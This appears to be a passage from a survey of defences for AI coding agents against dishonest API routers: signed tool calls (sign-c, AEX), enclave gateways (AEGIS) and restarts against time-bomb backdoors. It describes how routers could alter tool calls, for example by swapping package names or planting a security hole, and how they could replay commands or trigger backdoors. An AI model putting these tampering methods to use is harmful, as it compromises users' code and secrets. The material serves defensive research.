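Luo and colleagues based their signing scheme, sign-c, on DKIM, which lets the recipient of an email check that no server along the way altered the signed parts. A program at the provider signs the parts of each answer that the agent will act on. A small program on the user's machine, called a shim, checks the signature before the agent acts. The scheme requires no changes to the agent or the model.

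The signature covers four things:

*b* = (session, turn, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*)))

Here *q* is the client's request, *c* is the executable part of the answer, κ puts a message into a standard form, and *H* is a hash. The session and turn numbers prevent replays. Without them, a router could save a validly signed command to delete a folder and deliver it again later. The hash of the request ties the answer to that request. Otherwise, a router could send the provider a different request and pass on a harmful answer with a valid signature. The shim also signs each outgoing request for the provider's program to check.

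The standard form of an answer contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments. It also contains the finish reason, a field that gives the client the reason the model stopped, such as to call a tool. It leaves out the model's explanation and the token counts.

The standard form is necessary because honest routers often rebuild messages. They may reorder the fields or change the spacing, which doesn't affect the meaning but would break a signature over the raw bytes. Developers would soon turn off a check that stopped their agents over such harmless changes. With sign-c, the original and rebuilt messages reduce to the same standard form, so the check passes. But if the router changes an argument from *requests* to *reqeusts*, the hash no longer matches and the shim rejects the answer.

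Luo and colleagues used 439 pairs of original and altered answers to test which parts of an answer a signature should cover. Signatures that left out the executable fields detected no alterations. Signatures that covered both those fields and the model's prose rejected every reformatted answer. Signing only the tool calls and the finish reason exposed every alteration without causing any legitimate answers to be rejected.

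This leaves the prose unprotected, so a router could still change the explanation to recommend that the developer install a package by hand. Some agents run code they find in the ordinary text of an answer, and for those agents the standard form would have to cover that text too.

### When the signature is missing

A router could delete the signature, so the scheme would protect nobody if the shim let unsigned answers through. The shim therefore needs advance information about which services sign their answers and with what key. It can fetch this information from the provider's own web domain. For users who can reach only the router, the shim's installer includes the information. Browsers similarly come with a list of websites that they must never contact over an unencrypted connection.

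Luo and colleagues list what a dishonest router can then try. If it deletes the signature, forges one, or sends the request to a model with a different key, the answer fails the signature check. The router can also refuse to forward anything, but the user will notice.

The scheme's weak point is how the customer gets the shim. A customer who downloads it from a link in the reseller's set-up guide may get the reseller's key instead of the provider's, and every altered answer would then pass the signature check. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the shim and its keys must reach the user through a channel that the router doesn't control.

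### How sign-c performed

To test the scheme, Luo and colleagues built a router that rewrote one edit in a bug fix so that the code still worked but contained a security hole. In 60 runs on Django, a Python web framework, the code failed a hidden security check 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% without tampering. An allowlist of domains and packages can't catch an edit like this because there is no domain or package to check. The best content detector they tried caught 30% of the altered answers on a set of programming exercises and 9% on Django. The shim rejected all 353 altered answers from the exercises and all 58 from Django, because it checks where a command came from rather than whether it looks suspicious.

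It also accepted all 694 unaltered answers in a separate test. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of false rejections could still be about 0.4%, or two a week for an agent that receives 500 answers a week. The larger uncertainty is that the tests covered only reordered fields and changed spacing, not conversion between providers' formats or reassembly of streamed answers, which arrive in pieces. Routers routinely do both, so sign-c might reject more legitimate answers in practice.

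The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call. The reported overhead of 0.0167% is this delay divided by the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. The same delay would add about 0.3% to a one-second response, which is still too small to notice.

Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves, on a copy of the open-source router new-api, and no provider took part in these tests. They argue that a provider would do the same work. That is reasonable for estimating the delay, but it doesn't show that a provider would want to sign responses.

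### Routers with a good reason to edit

Some routers are supposed to change messages. For example, a company's router might remove customers' names from answers or combine a streamed answer into a single message. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signing scheme that allows for this. A trusted signer, ideally the provider, signs a link between the request and the complete answer. Any approved intermediary that changes the answer adds a signed receipt with hashes of the answer before and after the change.

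Suppose the provider signs an answer whose hash is *A*, and the company's filter removes a name and signs a receipt recording the change from *A* to *B*. The client checks that the answer it received has hash *B* and that both signatures come from keys it trusts. If a reseller between the filter and the client swaps a package name, the hash no longer matches *B*, and the reseller has no trusted key to sign a receipt for the change.

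A receipt identifies who changed an answer but doesn't show that the change was harmless. If a customer approves a dishonest reseller as an editor, the reseller can sign a receipt for *reqeusts* and the client will accept it. Guan likewise warns that a valid chain of receipts doesn't prove that the edits were correct or reasonable.

For streamed answers, AEX computes a running hash that combines each new piece with everything before it, so removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value. If an intermediary has edited the stream, the client cannot verify any of it until the last piece arrives. An agent would therefore have to wait for the final signature before running any tool call.

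A client can mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error. But a dishonest router could remove the mark from the request, so the client still has to reject unsigned answers itself. Guan tested AEX only with a simulated provider on one machine, where checking an answer took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

### A router that can't read the traffic

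Signatures stop a router from altering answers, but not from copying the passwords in them. sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the message between the shim and the provider's program, leaving readable only what the router needs to forward it, such as the model's name. Like signing, this depends on the provider, whereas AEGIS, the enclave design by Xie and colleagues whose code audit the previous section described, hides the text from the router's operator without the provider's help.

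The customer runs a small program, the sidecar, between the agent and the router. The sidecar already has the hash of a version of the enclave's code that the customer has checked. A session then works like this:

1. The sidecar sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The enclave returns an attestation containing the hash of the running code, the random number, and a hash of the certificate that the enclave uses for encryption.
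3. The sidecar checks the hardware's signature and all three values. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
4. If everything matches, the sidecar sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The enclave asks the operator's ordinary machine, the host, which provider account to use. It then forwards the request to the provider unchanged and returns the answer unchanged.

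The random number stops the operator from reusing an old attestation, and the certificate's hash stops the operator from presenting a genuine enclave's attestation while decrypting the traffic somewhere else. Some attested gateways let the client check the attestation only after it has sent its request, by which time a dishonest operator may already have any passwords in the request.

The 851 lines that handle the plain text run inside the enclave, and the rest of the router stays on the host. Xie and colleagues summarise the host as seeing only usage data, but their detailed list also includes the customer's key for the router, the model's name, and the size and timing of every message. They cite research that reconstructed text from the sizes and timing of streamed answers, and note that a router's operator is particularly well placed to do this. The enclave could hide the sizes by padding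 messages, but AEGIS doesn't yet do so.

A backdoor on the host could still be triggered by the account, the hour or the size of a message, but it could only do things like refuse or delay a request, or choose among the accounts and destinations that the enclave permits. Xie and colleagues tried four attacks, including swapping a package name and tampering only after a trigger. All four succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS needed no separate defence against the triggered attack, because the host could not rewrite an answer at any point.

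AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding program running outside an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounts for about two. The delay grows with request size, to 52 milliseconds at one megabyte and 183 at four, a size that requests with images can reach. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. Requests to real providers took a median of about a second, so users would hardly notice the delay except on very large requests.

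The protection covers only one step in a chain of routers. Xie and colleagues used AEGIS to reach three services, one of which, OpenRouter, is itself a router and decrypts the text. They suggest that an enclave could require an attestation from the next router before forwarding anything, but they haven't built this. The enclave also identifies a provider by its web certificate, so an attacker with a fraudulently issued certificate could impersonate the provider.

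Finally, customers have to trust the hardware. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and the design assumes that their isolation and signatures work. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leaks through the processor's behaviour, but cite earlier research that broke other enclaves in these ways. Such a flaw could give the operator back the access that AEGIS is meant to remove.

### A contract for each request

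AEGIS forwards requests without converting them, so the agent has to use the provider's own format. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes an enclave that can also adapt a request for a particular provider, switch to a backup and calculate the price. The client limits these choices with a contract it sends with the request.

For example, a contract might require the router to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. An answer from B would then violate the contract if the router hadn't tried A, even though B is on the list. Such a rule prohibits the router from quietly sending selected customers to a cheaper service.

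At the end of a request, the enclave signs a record of the providers it tried, the token usage, the price and a hash of the answer. The client compares this record with the contract and with what it received. The host can withhold the record and leave the answer unconfirmed, so Wang and Tian advise applications to wait for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. With AEGIS, an agent can act on each part of a streamed answer as soon as it arrives, because the encrypted connection to the enclave protects each part.

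The added delay of 0.442 milliseconds that Wang and Tian report isn't comparable with the figure for AEGIS, because they measured it without an enclave and as the increase in 95th-percentile delay over an ordinary gateway. Their enclave version completed 30 real requests, each with a single permitted provider. They tested switching to a backup only against simulated services. The extra features also give the customer more code to audit.

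### Resetting a router before it can count

Chip designers have a similar problem, because a component from an outside supplier may contain a time bomb that no test runs long enough to set off. Waksman and Sethumadhavan (2011), in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, propose switching each component off and on again before it has run as long as its tests did.

Suppose engineers test a component for 1,048,576 clock cycles and it works correctly. If it contains a counter that triggers a backdoor, the counter's threshold must be higher than that. A simple trusted circuit then resets the component before it has run for that many cycles, which returns the counter to zero, so the backdoor never starts even if nobody has found it. Combined with two other techniques, the resets slowed a simulated processor by less than 1% on average.

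A company could try the same with a router it hosts. After testing the router with 10,000 realistic requests, the company could restart it from a clean copy every 5,000 requests. A counter kept only in the program's memory would then never get past 5,000. But this use of resets is untested, and routers differ from chips in ways that make it much weaker.

The main difficulty is that some information has to survive the reset. A processor must keep track of its place in the program it is running, so the designers save that outside the component. A backdoor might try to hide its count in the saved data. According to *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, a later overview of this research, a backdoor can't do this unnoticed, because the component would have to produce incorrect output during the tests, and a single honest engineer could spot that.

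A backdoored router doesn't need a hidden counter, because its database legitimately records how much each customer has used and keeps that count through every restart. Waksman and Sethumadhavan faced a small version of this problem with performance counters, which some processors use to count events such as clock cycles. They describe such a counter as essentially a harmless time-bomb trigger, and they move it to a small trusted unit that doesn't share its total with the other components.

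A company could similarly move billing to a separate program that sends the router only a decision to accept or reject each request. AEGIS comes close to this, since its enclave keeps nothing in memory between requests. But the host still sends the enclave an account name and a credential with each request, and a backdoor in the enclave could treat either as a signal, so the enclave's code still needs to be audited.

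Routers also have many ways to tell the time. A component on a chip depends on a clock signal, but a router can read the date from its own machine or from a provider's reply, and a restart changes neither. A restart also doesn't affect triggers that depend on a keyword, a tool or a type of project. For triggers of that kind, Waksman and Sethumadhavan encrypt data before it enters a component that only moves it around, so the component can't recognise a secret code. Similarly, sign-c's encryption layer prevents a router that only forwards messages from recognising such triggers.

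A customer can't restart a remote router. They could open a new account before the old one reaches the number of requests they tested, which would keep a per-account count below that number. This wouldn't help against a router that counts requests by network address or waits for a date.

### What each design leaves

| Design | Altered tool calls | Copied secrets | Who has to take part | Main remaining weaknesses |
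|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c, signatures only | Client rejects them | Not prevented | Provider and client | Secrets in plain text; a false key supplied with the shim |
| sign-c with encryption | Client rejects them | Router can't read the message body | Provider and client | A false key supplied with the shim |
| AEX | Client rejects them, if it refuses unsigned answers | Not prevented | A trusted signer, the client and every intermediary that edits | A dishonest signer or approved editor |
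| AEGIS | Host can't make them | Host can't read the text | Operator and client | Hardware flaws; faults the audit missed; other routers in the chain |
| Gateway-path provenance | Host can't make them unnoticed | Host can't read the text | Operator and client | Hardware flaws; more code to audit |
| Regular restarts | Prevented only if the trigger is a count held in memory | Not prevented | Whoever runs the router | Dates, stored counts and triggers that read the request |

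None of these designs can force a router to deliver anything, so an operator could still use a trigger to cut off a customer on the day of an important deadline. This would harm the customer, but they would notice at once and could switch to another service, so the operator couldn't quietly repeat it for months.

They also don't protect against a dishonest provider, a backdoored model or prompt injection, so customers would still benefit from an allowlist gate.

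Provider signatures work better than enclaves in long chains, because the client checks the answer against the provider's key no matter how many routers handled it. An enclave protects the text only from its own operator, but it can also keep passwords secret. Using both would limit the damage from a hardware flaw, since an operator who broke into the enclave could read the traffic but couldn't alter a signed command.

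### Who has adopted them

Enclaves are further along than signatures. Xie and colleagues name three existing attested gateways, from OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala, but class all three as services that transform the traffic and that the client can verify only after sending its request. An honest operator has some reason to adopt an enclave, because it gives customers evidence that competitors can't match, but an anonymous reseller who makes money from customers' passwords has a strong reason to avoid one.

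Signing could protect that reseller's customers without the reseller's consent, but only if providers start to sign their responses. Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider could put the signature in an extra header on each response and publish its key on its website. Existing clients would ignore the header, so a provider could start signing without waiting for anyone else. Luo and colleagues sent their findings and a proposed fix to the maintainers of new-api and to agent vendors, including Anthropic.

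Researchers wrote in May 2026 that providers attached no tags that would let a client verify an answer. Liu and colleagues had also found no major provider that signed its tool calls. Neither statement covers the rest of 2026, so it is unconfirmed whether any provider had begun signing tool calls by December.
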